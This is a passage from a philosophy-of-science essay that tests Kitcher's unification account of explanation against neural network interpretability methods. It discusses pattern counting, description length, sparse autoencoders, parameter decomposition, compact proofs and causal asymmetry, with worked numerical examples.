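| F can be inherited. | God willed that F can be inherited. |
| Nothing changed F along either line of descent. | God willed that nothing change F along either line of descent. |
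| | Whatever God wills happens. |
| Therefore, members of G and G′ have F. | Therefore, members of G and G′ have F. |

If we do this to every pattern in science, the collection of ordinary patterns and the collection of twins have the same number of patterns and the same conclusions. They are also equally stringent by Roland's measure, because every filling of an ordinary pattern gives a filling of its twin, and vice versa. The conclusion in the table is about groups of organisms and a trait, so filling it in can't produce just any sentence.

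The religious collection may even do better. Kitcher wrote in 1981 that a collection unifies more if its patterns share a common core. The religious patterns all share an outer shell instead, but Roland sees nothing in the form of the patterns that would make a shared core unify more than a shared shell.

Kitcher's principle for removing the parts of a theory that explain nothing does not let us leave God out. The principle is to trust only what the theory's successful explanatory patterns refer to, and the religious patterns refer to God in almost every line. We could look at the ordinary patterns instead and conclude that God explains nothing, but that assumes we have already chosen the ordinary collection over the religious one. Roland thinks appealing to Ockham's razor is circular in the same way, since on Kitcher's account we find out which things exist by finding the best patterns.

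Roland solves this by accepting that the world has a causal order that doesn't depend on how we unify our beliefs. We could then say God is idle because he isn't among the causes we find. Kitcher resists this because he doubts anyone can explain how we would know about such an order.

A less drastic solution, based on Schurz and Lambert's scheme, may be enough. The religious patterns each have one more premise than the ordinary ones, and they replace some plain observations with hypotheses about what God wanted. On that scheme, these differences count against them. Kitcher can't use this solution without changing his account, because he counts patterns, not premises.

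We could play a similar trick with any account of a network by putting "training favoured" in front of every line and adding that whatever training favours ends up in the network. The number of patterns would stay the same, and the account might sound deeper. But the extra words add nothing to the explanation if the finished network is our only evidence of what training favoured. Unlike God's will, training can be experimented on. Nanda and colleagues could test whether weight decay favours the general method by training networks without it.

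### Merging patterns

Another way to lower the count is to merge two patterns into one. Suppose a programmer combines the bank's loan network and the mammogram reader into a single program that runs the first on loan applications and the second on images. If each program counts as one pattern, the programmer has halved the number of patterns without learning anything about loans or mammograms.

Kitcher calls this gerrymandering. He imagines someone who accepts the usual explanations in every case but one, which they explain in a strange way. The strange explanation should count as an extra pattern, but they could write it into the usual pattern as an exception, so that the two count as one.

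Kitcher's answer is to restrict the vocabulary. Every predicate in a pattern, including those in its filling instructions, has to be *projectable*, which means roughly that the cases we have examined give us evidence about the ones we haven't. If a pattern contains a predicate that isn't projectable, we have to split it into simpler patterns that meet the condition, and count those.

The predicate "is a loan application or a mammogram" isn't projectable in this sense. Suppose we check a thousand loan applications and find that the combined program refuses everyone who has recently moved house. That gives us no evidence about how it reads mammograms of dense breast tissue. The combined program therefore counts as two patterns.

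The rule has to allow new vocabulary, because some of the best explanations in science needed it. Maxwell, for example, unified light and electricity by treating light as an electromagnetic wave. But if scientists may adopt new words whenever doing so improves unification, a cheat can propose a language in which "loan application or mammogram" is a legitimate category. Kitcher replies that anyone who proposes a new language has to answer the existing arguments against its categories. The cheat would have to explain how checking loans gives us evidence about mammograms, and would end up changing our views about evidence in general.

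Kitcher applies the same condition to new beliefs, and it can count against ideas that turn out to be right. In the 1920s and 1930s, supporters of continental drift could show that moving continents would unify many findings about geology, fossils and ancient climates. Geologists rejected the idea because they thought they knew that continents couldn't move.

For neural networks, we can sometimes test whether a category is projectable. A language model uses the same weights for many tasks, but it might still contain something like the programmer's switch. To find out, we could study one task and see whether what we learn holds for another. The probes in *Arithmetic in the Wild* passed this kind of test. If they had failed outside addition, we would have had less reason to treat the four tasks in that study as one pattern.

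The rule doesn't help with every merger. We can still count a whole bag of arithmetic heuristics as one pattern with a long filling, because words like "neuron" and "score" are projectable.

### One procedure for a whole subject

Mathematics is a harder case, because its merged pattern is legitimate. Kitcher means his account to cover mathematics, and he regards this as an advantage over causal accounts, since numbers don't cause anything. By the end of the eighteenth century, for example, mathematicians had formulas for solving equations up to the fourth degree, where the highest power is x⁴. Lagrange felt that having the formulas didn't explain why they exist. Galois later found a single criterion that covered all the cases, and Kitcher takes this to be the explanation Lagrange was looking for.

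*Beyond Unification* (Hafner and Mancosu, 2008) tests the account on real algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations and inequalities. Mathematicians can do this geometry with the real numbers or with other number systems, called real closed fields, that follow the same basic rules for adding, multiplying and comparing. One elementary theory brings together many separate theorems about these systems.

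According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Real closed field*, Alfred Tarski proved in 1940 that this theory is *complete*, meaning that for every sentence in its language, the axioms prove either the sentence or its negation. A computer can therefore settle any such sentence by listing proofs, shortest first, until one ends in the sentence or its negation.

More direct methods remove phrases like "there is" and "for every" one at a time. For example, they can simplify the sentence "for every b, there is an x such that x² + bx − 1 = 0". By the quadratic formula, such an x exists exactly when b² + 4 is at least zero. The sentence becomes "for every b, b² + 4 is at least zero", which is true because squares are never negative.

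As an argument pattern, this is very short:

1. The procedure answers "yes" to S.
2. Any sentence to which the procedure answers "yes" is true in every real closed field.
3. Therefore, S is true in every real closed field.

Any sentence in the theory's language may replace S, so one pattern covers the whole subject. The pattern restricts the vocabulary to addition, multiplication and order. It also passes Kitcher's 1981 test, because its conclusion isn't a bare letter, and its second premise is true. But a mechanical proof of this kind doesn't explain a theorem, as Hafner and Mancosu's case is meant to show. The proof establishes that the theorem is true but leaves out whatever a geometer would give as the reason.

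Kitcher could require every run of the procedure to be written out in full and count runs of different lengths as different patterns. But the derivations that fit his genetics patterns also vary in length, so it would be hard to justify splitting the procedure but not those patterns without some further reason.

### Running the network

The mathematician's procedure has a counterpart in AI, which is to run the network on input x and report the output. Anyone with the weights can do this, and the result is always right about what the network will do. As an explanation, though, it has a problem whether the argument pattern leaves the weights open or fixes them.

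If the weights are open, one pattern covers every network of a given design, but it hardly restricts what any of them does. A small example shows how little. Suppose we want a network that turns 1, 2 and 3 into 5, 2 and 9. We can use neurons that each have a threshold and output the amount by which the input exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't:

output = 5 − 3 × max(0, x − 1) + 10 × max(0, x − 2)

An input of 2 gives 5 − 3 = 2, and an input of 3 gives 5 − 6 + 10 = 9. Each further input needs only one more neuron, whatever output we want for it. If we numbered the 12,769 pairs in Nanda's task, a network with 12,768 of these neurons could give any set of answers, right or wrong. "It is a network with some weights" is therefore compatible with every possible table of outputs. A design of fixed size is compatible with fewer tables, but the mammogram reader has about eleven million weights, and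 the clinical trial has only 10,763 outputs to explain.

A pattern that fixes the weights is as stringent as anyone could want, and under Kitcher's 1989 rules it clearly ranks above one that leaves them open in stringency. But it covers only one network, so a hospital that retrains its mammogram reader a hundred times needs a hundred patterns. Training changed the weights of Nanda's network 40,000 times, so a full history of that small network would take about 40,000 patterns, although its method of getting the answers changed only once.

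Dalton's chemistry also leaves numbers open, and nobody thinks this stops it from explaining, but chemists in every laboratory use the same few numbers over and over. Ten elements have ten atomic weights, which have to serve for all 45 pairs of elements and every compound they form. A network also reuses its weights, on every image it classifies, but two hospitals that train the same design end up with different weights.

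Deriving the weights from the training run doesn't solve the problem either, because we then have to leave open or fix the training data instead of the weights.

The best escape is to do neither. The filling instructions can require the weights to belong to a certain class, wide enough to include many networks but narrow enough to determine what they do. The rotation method defines a class like this. For networks that do Nanda's addition task, the options compare as follows:

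| Weights the pattern allows | Networks covered | Answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Any weights | every network of the design | anything the design can produce |
| Weights that give correct answers | every network that adds correctly | only correct remainders |
| Weights that add by rotation | all five of Nanda's networks, and others like them | only correct remainders |
| One network's actual weights | one | only that network's answers |

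The rotation row avoids both sides of the dilemma because it covers networks with very different weights and still rules out every wrong answer. The row above it covers even more networks, but it is "p, therefore p" again, since the premise that the network's weights give correct answers only restates the conclusion that the network gives correct answers. Kitcher's criteria can't rank the two rows, because the rotation row is more stringent but covers fewer networks.

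We need a further rule to tell them apart. A reasonable one is that we must be able to check whether a network belongs to the class without first looking at the outputs we want to explain. A researcher can look for circles in the weights, or delete a frequency and see what breaks, but can check that the weights give correct answers only by working out the answers. The rule is close to Schurz and Lambert's idea, which Gijsbers sums up as "coherence minus circularity".

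This escape works only if somebody has found a suitable class. Researchers have found one for a small network that adds. For something like the mammogram reader, we would first have to discover what different mammogram readers share besides their design and their answers, and they may share very little.

### The case against stringency

One side of the dilemma depends on the idea that a loose pattern is a bad one. Blanco, Ginnobili and Lorenzano (2019), in *La capacidad unificadora de las teorías científicas*, argue that Kitcher has this backwards. They agree that a theory shouldn't get credit for being so flexible that it fits everything, as the claim that a god willed it does. But in their view, requiring stringency also counts against the best theories in science, which apply to very different things in very different ways.

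Newton's second law is their main example. They quote Thomas Kuhn, who pointed out that "force equals mass times acceleration" is more of a template than a law. It becomes one equation for a falling body, another for a pendulum, and a pair of equations for two connected oscillators. Stathis Psillos adds that no filling instructions could list the forces that may go into the template, because there are too many kinds and scientists may not have discovered them all. Kitcher admits that Newtonian explanations in general use several similar patterns.

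Blanco and colleagues conclude that variety is a sign of unifying power. "All bodies have mass" may well apply to more things than Newton's second law does, but it unifies less because it applies to all of them in the same way. Newton's achievement was to connect things that had seemed unrelated.

They instead describe a theory as a net. A guiding principle sits at the top and is too general to imply much on its own. Special laws below it fill in what the principle leaves open for narrower ranges of cases. They don't follow from the principle, because each one adds information. In the theory of natural selection, the principle connects an organism's traits with its success in reproducing, and the special laws describe the different routes to success, such as living longer, attracting more mates or producing more young. "A god willed it" has no special laws, so it doesn't form a net. In *Explanatory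 unification and conceptualization*, Petkov (2015) also looks to a theory's content, holding that whether its unification is explanatory depends on its core concepts.

The complaint about Newton is fair, but requiring a net excludes less than it might seem to. A religion with many gods could have special laws too, with one god in charge of the sea, another in charge of the harvest, and rules about what angers each of them. These laws would form a net covering very varied things. Its fault is that the special laws are false, or so vague that they fit any storm and any harvest. If they are vague, the obvious complaint is that they aren't stringent enough.

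Nets make better sense of neural networks. The pattern with open weights looks like a guiding principle. It directs us to look for weights and a fixed sequence of calculations, but we can explain almost nothing with it until we add special laws, such as the rotation method. The template that McCracken and colleagues proposed for the clock and the pizza could sit between the guiding principle and the rotation method, as a looser law with more specific ones beneath it, so we would no longer have to choose between the template and the methods it covers.

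But we can't reward a theory-net for the variety of applications its guiding principle has. People use the transformer design for text, images and arithmetic, so by that standard it would unify more than most theories in biology, even if nobody knew how a single transformer worked. It seems better to let the guiding principle be loose but require the special laws to be stringent. We would then count the special laws as the patterns, and a neural network that works by thousands of separate heuristics would have thousands of them, even if we could write down its design neatly.

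## Measuring length instead of number

Joining three thousand heuristics with "and" turns them into a single pattern but doesn't shorten the text. It therefore seems natural to measure an explanation's length instead of counting its patterns.

### Bits for the rule and bits for the mistakes

The usual unit of length is the bit, which records one yes-or-no choice. According to the *minimum description length* principle, the best hypothesis is the one that gives the shortest two-part description of the data. The first part states the hypothesis, and the second adds whatever a reader needs to recover the data exactly.

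Suppose the bank's network has decided 1,000 loan applications, and we want to send the decisions to someone who already has the applications. Listing the decisions takes 1,000 bits. A decision tree might be shorter. If the application form has 32 entries, it takes 5 bits to specify which entry a test uses, and 10 more to pick one of 1,024 thresholds. A tree with eleven tests then needs 165 bits for the tests, 12 for the answers at its twelve ends, and 23 for its shape, or 200 in all. Correcting the tree's mistakes takes another 10 bits to say how many there are, plus 10 to identify each one.

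| Description | Bits for the tree | Mistakes | Bits for the mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of decisions | 0 | none | 1,000 (the list itself) | 1,000 |
| Tree with 1 test | 20 | 70 | 710 | 730 |
| Tree with 11 tests | 200 | 20 | 210 | 410 |
| Tree with 50 tests | 902 | 0 | 10 | 912 |

The tree with one test has the fewest patterns, and the tree with fifty makes no mistakes, but the tree with eleven has the shortest description. Kitcher never said how much extra coverage justifies one more pattern, but here description length gives an exact threshold. Another test adds 18 bits to the description and each mistake adds 10, so a test is worth adding if it removes at least two mistakes.

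Description length also reflects Prasetya's complaint about the mammogram reader's millions of premises. The model's weights take about 179 million bits, at 16 bits each. A list of the categories it chose in the clinical trial takes 2 bits for each of the 10,763 images, or about 21,500 bits. The weights would be the shorter description only if the list covered more than about 89 million mammograms.

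But a short description can be as uninformative as a low pattern count. "It always gives the right remainder" is shorter than the rotation account of the network that adds, but it doesn't explain how the network computes the remainder.

### How much the language matters

These totals depend on the code. If the code had to allow for 1,024 entries on the form, every test would take 5 more bits.

The most general codes are programming languages. We can describe any data by a program that prints it, and the length of the shortest such program is the data's *Kolmogorov complexity*, named after Andrey Kolmogorov, who proposed the measure in the 1960s. It still depends on the language, but a theorem limits how much. A language is universal if it can express every possible computation. For any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for all data x,

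|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in U. To prove this, we write an interpreter for V in the language U, meaning a program that reads V programs and carries them out. If we put the interpreter in front of the shortest V program for x, we get a U program for x. So K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

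Since c is the same for all data, it hardly matters for descriptions billions of bits long, but it matters a great deal for short explanations. The tree with eleven tests beats the tree with one by 320 bits, while an interpreter can easily take tens of thousands. Only a lead of more than 2c is certain to remain after a change of language, because the change might lengthen the leading explanation by c and shorten its rival by c.

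A dishonest grader could exploit this by inventing a language in which the program "0" prints the hundred million weights of the bank's network, and any program that begins with "1" runs the rest of its text in an ordinary language. This language is universal and satisfies the theorem, yet it describes the weights in one bit and makes every other description only one bit longer. As with Kitcher's artificial predicates, anyone who proposes a language has to defend it on grounds other than the ranking it produces.

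Even in a fixed universal language, no program can find the shortest description of every piece of data. If one could, we could write another program that goes through all possible data in order and prints the first item whose shortest description is at least a million bits long. That program would need perhaps ten thousand bits, but it would itself be a description of the item, which is a contradiction. We can't solve the problem by running every shorter program to see what it prints, because some programs run forever and we can't always tell which. A grader can therefore set an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation by finding one of that length, but usually can't rule out a shorter one.

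Interpretability researchers get round this by choosing a much simpler code, in which they can calculate lengths, and comparing explanations only within it.

### Sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each list has 768 numbers, and a single number rarely means much by itself. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to convert this list into a much longer one, with perhaps 25,000 numbers that are nearly all zero, and then rebuild the original from it. Each position in the longer list is a *feature* with its own fixed direction. The autoencoder rebuilds the activations by multiplying each active feature's direction by its number in the list and adding the results. Researchers hope to match each feature with something they can name.

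Training usually penalises both the number of active features and errors in the rebuilt activations. At the extreme, this produces a dictionary (the whole set of features) with a separate feature for every text the model might read. Only one feature is active for each text, but the dictionary explains nothing.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing between autoencoders by description length instead. They imagine sending the activations to a friend with a fixed tolerance for error. The message has to name each active feature and give its strength, so

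bits per token ≈ L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for a strength, and D is the number of features in the dictionary. One published autoencoder for GPT-2 has 65 active features out of 25,000. With 7 bits for each strength, a token takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits.

For the extreme dictionary, with one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, they give 13,993 bits. This looks like a slip, because they seem to have multiplied the 1,999 bits for the feature's name by the 7 bits for its strength, whereas the formula adds them. The correct figure is 2,006. The autoencoder still needs the fewest bits, but by a much smaller margin, and the extreme dictionary now needs fewer than the raw activations.

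The real problem with the extreme dictionary is its size. Ayonrinde and colleagues don't count the bits needed to send the dictionary, because the friend needs it only once. This is reasonable for the ordinary autoencoder. Its dictionary contains 19.2 million numbers, or about 134 million bits at 7 bits each, and it saves 3,971 bits per token, so the savings exceed the dictionary's size after about 34,000 tokens. The savings from the extreme dictionary would never exceed its size, because it has more entries than anyone could ever use.

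Their experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on the images and compared those with the same error. The smallest dictionaries contained dots and fragments, and the largest contained nearly whole digits from the collection. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes. This result fits Kitcher's account, since a few strokes in different combinations make up all ten digits, much as a few argument patterns yield many conclusions.

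Description length can also limit *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Suppose two features, A and B, are each present 10% of the time. Adding a third feature for "A and B together", and keeping the first two for when A or B occurs alone, always lowers the average number of active features but doesn't always shorten the message. If A and B are independent, they occur together 1% of the time, and splitting increases the information needed to specify which features are present from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. If they occur together 8% of the time, splitting reduces it to 0.685 bits, so by this measure the combination should have its own feature.

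However, the measure rewards reuse only weakly. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit for each active feature. For the GPT-2 autoencoder, that would mean 25,000 more features but only 65 more bits per token, less than 5% of the total, even if each new feature were useful in only one context. A researcher can also shorten the description by tolerating more error.

A deeper problem is that the features describe activations but not the calculations that produce them. Some features may have almost no effect on what the network does. In their later assessment, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that description length gives researchers a principled way to choose the size of a dictionary, but that how to ensure the features matter to the network's behaviour is still an open question.

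### Splitting up the weights

*Parameter decomposition* starts from the weights a network uses to calculate. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long list and look for a set of lists, called components, that add up to it. Each component should be simple, and as few as possible should be necessary for any one input.

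A component is simple if it has a low *rank*. A rank-one weight matrix measures how far its input points in one direction and moves its output a proportional amount along another. A rank-two matrix does this for two pairs of directions and adds the results.

The ideal objective is a description length. For each input, describing an active component takes log₂ C bits to name it, where C is the number of components, plus α bits for each unit of its rank. The researcher chooses α. Suppose there are 1,024 components, so that naming one takes 10 bits, and α is 8. Two components of rank one then take 18 bits each when active. If we merge them into one component of rank two, it takes 26 bits whenever either half is needed. Merging saves bits if both halves are needed on more than 44% of the inputs that need at least one of them. With α at 2, the threshold drops to 17%, and at zero the whole network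 can merge into a single component. How far patterns can be merged therefore still depends on the researcher's choice of α.

Braun and colleagues tested a practical version of this objective on toy networks whose workings they already knew. In one network, each of 40 inputs had its own column of weights in a space of only 10 dimensions. The method found a component for each column that pointed in almost exactly the right direction but was about 6% too short. In another, 50 neurons computed 100 functions, so each neuron contributed to several. The method found a component for each function, although some components also partly computed a second function. The method also needed careful tuning, and each component took up as much memory as the whole network.

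*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation the method requires by using only rank-one pieces, each inside a single matrix. A small separate network estimates how important each piece is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then weakens the unimportant pieces by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. The objective penalises importance, so a piece gets a high value only if the output depends on it. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones.

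In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a real but small language model, with four layers and 67 million weights. They replaced some of the random tests with an adversary, an optimisation procedure that searches for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unimportant pieces. The decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces in all and an average of 205 for each token. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training, compared with 82% when all the pieces are on.

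The adversary prevents a trick similar to listing memorised answers. For every input in the training data, someone could invent a separate component that produces the right output, declare it the only important one, and add a final component that makes the total equal the real weights. Each input would then need only one component, the fewest possible, but the set would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. This set fails the test because unimportant components must be harmless in any combination, and the invented ones interfere with the answer if the adversary leaves some of them switched on.

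This requirement also makes the number of pieces less arbitrary. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with room for about 19,000, 39,000, 78,000 and 156,000 pieces. Each time the method used between 6,500 and 7,000, counting pieces that were active at least once in a million tokens. For comparison, they trained *transcoders*, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input. These used nearly all their features whether the dictionary had 4,000 or 32,000. To count the patterns in a network, we need a number that doesn't grow whenever we allow for more patterns, and the decomposition results are the best evidence so far that such a number exists.

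It is less clear that the method rewards reuse. The main penalty depends on how many pieces each input needs, not on the total number of pieces. A second penalty works against reuse, because it penalises a piece that matters for half the inputs more than two pieces combined that each matter for a quarter. This penalty is meant to separate unrelated mechanisms that happen to fit into one rank-one matrix, and Bushnaq and colleagues justify it by arguing that a frequently used piece has to be stated more precisely. Applied to genetics, though, it would favour separate patterns for peas and anaemia over Mendel's single pattern for both.

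The test with weakened pieces protects shared mechanisms. If a network uses the same weights for two tasks, splitting those weights produces two pieces that both tasks need, which raises the main penalty. The objective gives no credit for sharing, but reuse survives because the network needs the shared piece.

A researcher could still get a flattering result by using a weak adversary. After 20 search steps, the adversary makes the model's predictions moderately worse. After 320 steps it ruins them, and the measured difference from the original model is nearly fifty times as large as it was after 20. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack, since a long enough search can add up tiny disturbances from hundreds of pieces that play no real part. They suggest testing against changes people would realistically want to make, which is sensible but lets the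 researcher choose the standard. They also acknowledge that the length of the list of weights is only a stand-in for the length of the calculation, which is what they would like to minimise, and that nobody has a general measure of how simple a calculation is.

### Proofs that a network is accurate

One way to measure a whole calculation is to prove that a network gets nearly all its answers right. Anyone can prove this by trying every input, but someone who understands the network should be able to write a shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore measure understanding by how short a proof it makes possible and how much accuracy the proof guarantees.

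The study used 151 small transformers trained to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks attend more to larger numbers, then copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

A proof has two parts. One is a general argument that a certain calculation gives a safe lower bound on the accuracy of any network with this design. The other is the calculation itself, carried out on the weights of one network. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions, which use their understanding of the network to different degrees. These are four of them, with averages for the 151 networks:

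| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention and copying work | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without one refinement | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the fact that order hardly matters and treats the network's attention separately from its copying. It is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantee gets worse quickly as the proofs get shorter still. The networks contain small irregularities that the interpretation doesn't explain, and a proof has to cover the worst way they could combine. That worst case can be terrible even when the irregularities do little harm in practice, so some of the short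 proofs guarantee almost nothing.

Length here means the number of steps in the calculation, not the length of its description. "Try every input" is a very short instruction and counts as a single pattern on Kitcher's account, but carrying it out takes 140 trillion operations. Measuring length therefore rates an argument that covers all the cases at once much higher than one that repeats the same steps for each case. Kitcher's account failed to separate Newton's proof of the area law from a million-step simulation of Mars in this way.

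Within one network, compact proofs reward reuse more directly than the other two methods do. They don't reward reuse across networks. The same general argument worked for all 151 transformers, but the length of each proof includes only the calculation for one of them. Gross and colleagues leave out the general argument because it is much shorter than the calculation. The general argument also can't include facts specific to one network, since it has to hold for every network of the design.

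A valid proof can't overstate a network's accuracy, but a researcher can make it very short by accepting a guarantee too weak to be useful. Researchers haven't agreed on how many extra operations one more percentage point of guaranteed accuracy is worth. As with Kitcher's criteria, one proof clearly ranks above another only if it is at least as good on both length and guaranteed accuracy, and better on one of them.

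Wu and colleagues later applied the method to networks that had learned the operations of mathematical groups, such as ways of shuffling a set of objects. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that two earlier teams had proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model. A proof might help to settle such disputes. Jaburi, Gross and others have also worked on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretations. This could make proofs shorter, but it changes the network instead of improving the explanation. In 2025, nobody yet knew how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

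### Virtues and a formula for unification

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as one of more than a dozen explanatory virtues, which they draw from Bayesian statistics, Thomas Kuhn, the physicist David Deutsch and Hempel's model of explanation by laws. Some virtues, such as accuracy and success with new observations, concern how well an explanation fits the evidence, while others, such as consistency and simplicity, concern the explanation itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity, which can rank explanations differently: the number of things an explanation mentions, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. Kitcher's pattern count is closest to the first.

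They borrow from Deutsch the idea that a good explanation is *hard to vary*. Someone who explains winter by a goddess's grief could swap in another goddess without changing any prediction, whereas someone who explains it by the tilt of the Earth's axis has no such freedom. Formally, an explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it increases

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

where accuracy is the probability that E gives to the data. This is the two-part description length again with the sign reversed. The first term corresponds to the bits needed for the data once we have E, and the second to the bits needed for E. So for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, an explanation is hard to vary when no small edit would make the total description shorter.

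They judge compact proofs a promising method because the proofs account for many of the virtues and directly optimise accuracy and simplicity. They are more critical of the field as a whole, writing that most methods don't try to explain many phenomena with the same building blocks and that unification is among the virtues researchers most often neglect. They would like to see explanations whose parts recur across tasks and models. One candidate for such a part is the *induction head*, a mechanism in language models that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The same induction heads seem to help with many tasks.

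They also offer a formula, which makes unification something one could calculate:

Unif(E) = expected value of log₂ [P(all the observations | E) ÷ product of P(each observation | E)]

The formula compares the probability of all the observations together, given E, with the product of their separate probabilities given E. Suppose ten people send the bank identical applications, and E is only the claim that the network will make the same decision on all of them, with approval and refusal equally likely. Each approval has a probability of ½, so the product for ten approvals is 1/1,024. The probability of all ten approvals together is ½, which is 512 times as high, so E scores log₂ 512 = 9 bits.

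If a better explanation implies that the network will approve all ten, every probability is 1, so the ratio is 1 and the score is zero. Any explanation that makes every observation certain also scores zero, including all of Kitcher's derivations once their premises are filled in. Someone could therefore raise an explanation's score by deleting a piece of information that all the observations depend on.

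The formula makes more sense if we apply it to a pattern before filling in the letters. Dalton's pattern leaves the atomic weights open, so it can't predict the proportions of hydrogen and oxygen in water. But once a chemist has measured them, the pattern gives the proportions in hydrogen peroxide. Each measurement makes the other more probable, so the pattern gets a positive score. With the atomic weights filled in, the score is zero, even though the chemistry is the same.

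## Checking that the derivation follows causes

Neither a pattern count nor a description length depends on whether a derivation goes from cause to effect or from effect to cause. The height of a flagpole and the length of its shadow follow from each other by the same laws, in arguments of the same length. Kitcher still thinks that counting patterns rules out explaining the height by the shadow, because the two arguments belong to patterns that differ greatly in what else can be derived with them.

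### Heights from shadows

We already explain the sizes of things with what Kitcher calls the *origin-and-development* pattern. For a flagpole, the premises are that the designer intended a certain height, that the builders followed the plan, and that nothing has altered the pole since. A star or a mountain range goes through more changes, but the same pattern explains its size.

Someone who also wants to derive heights from shadows can either add a shadow pattern to the explanatory store or replace the origin-and-development pattern with it. Adding it raises the count by one without yielding any sizes that we couldn't already derive. Replacing the old pattern keeps the count the same, but we can then no longer derive the sizes of objects in the dark, which cast no shadows.

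Kitcher grants an opponent's point that a tower in the dark is still disposed to cast a shadow if someone lights it. A clear pane of glass would cast one if someone painted it, and so would an embryo's gut if someone unrolled it and shone a light on it. A DNA molecule would leave a mark of the right width if someone coated and irradiated it. But a single pattern for all these cases needs a predicate that joins the dispositions with "or". Such a predicate isn't projectable, so we have to count a separate pattern for each disposition.

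Kitcher treats the hexed salt in much the same way. Magicians have hexed only some of the world's salt, so an explanation by hexing covers less than ordinary chemistry does. If we replace "hexed" with "hexable", the explanation covers all salt, but we could delete the word without losing anything.

Gijsbers finds a gap in the argument about the flagpole. We may know the length of a pole's shadow and the position of the sun but not who built the pole or when. The shadow pattern then lets us derive the pole's height, which we couldn't otherwise do, so adding it may improve the store. Kitcher can avoid this by assuming that we know the history of every object, but he wanted an account that works for the beliefs people actually have.

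### Patterns that run backwards

Eric Barnes (1992), in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, argued that Kitcher's account can't distinguish explanations from derivations that run from effect to cause. In one of his cases, palaeontologists find a fossil and derive from it that a dinosaur with a certain skeleton once existed. They don't know why the skeleton evolved, so they have no other way to derive this conclusion. Kitcher's account then seems to imply that the fossil explains the skeleton.

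In *Unification*, Todd Jones restates a reply he first gave in 1995. Biologists already have a Darwinian pattern for explaining skeletons, which starts from the skeletons of an animal's ancestors and the pressures of natural selection. In the dinosaur's case, they aren't sure enough of the premises to complete the derivation. But they can still use the pattern to derive a less detailed conclusion from what they know, or a detailed one from premises they admit are speculative. Jones argues that a unificationist can prefer either of these to a complete derivation that needs an extra pattern. The Darwinian derivation also resembles others in biology, and Kitcher counts similarity among patterns in a set's favour.

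This is a good reply about fossils, where the forward pattern is already in use, but it doesn't help if a backward pattern can replace the forward one everywhere. Barnes's other example is a closed system that obeys Newton's laws, in which we can calculate earlier states from later ones as easily as the reverse. Suppose a ball rolls along a track at a steady 2 metres per second. It is at the 3-metre mark at noon and at the 23-metre mark ten seconds later. We can derive either position from the other, and each derivation uses one law, one speed and one position.

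Gijsbers builds a general rival to origin-and-development in this way and calls it *end-and-regression*. It derives an object's earlier states from its final state and the changes it went through. Origin-and-development can't derive an object's first state and end-and-regression can't derive its last, so the two are equal in coverage. They are also equal in number and stringency.

A unificationist could answer that forward and backward patterns tie only if we know far more than anyone does. If we put an ice cube in a cup of warm tea, we can derive that the ice will be gone in an hour. But we can't derive from a cup of lukewarm tea that it once contained ice, unless we know how every molecule is moving. With the rough information people usually have, forward patterns cover more than backward ones.

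But we have complete information about a neural network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps enough information in every layer to identify its input exactly. We could therefore, in principle, derive a user's prompt from the activations it produced, but nobody would accept those activations as an explanation of why the user typed it.

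### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Gijsbers draws a stronger conclusion in the title of his 2007 paper, *Why Unification Is Neither Necessary Nor Sufficient for Explanation*. He argues that unification isn't sufficient partly from backward patterns and partly from accidental generalizations, like the one about the bald school board.

He imagines that a tornado has destroyed a town and left only a list of its inhabitants, which records their clubs and whether they were bald. Every member of the Rotary club was bald. The pattern "x is in the Rotary; everyone in the Rotary is bald; so x is bald" yields a new conclusion for each member. If the club is big enough, those conclusions outweigh the drawback of adding a pattern, and on Kitcher's account John, a member, is bald because he joined the Rotary. Schurz and Lambert's scheme has the same problem. It avoids backward explanations only by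 giving extra credit to arguments that run from cause to effect, which requires already knowing the causes.

The case against necessity starts from an example of Schurz's. You are sitting in your third-floor office when your colleague Peter falls past the window. Schurz thinks a good explanation has to start from something that needs less explaining than the fall, such as the fire brigade testing a new jumping sheet.

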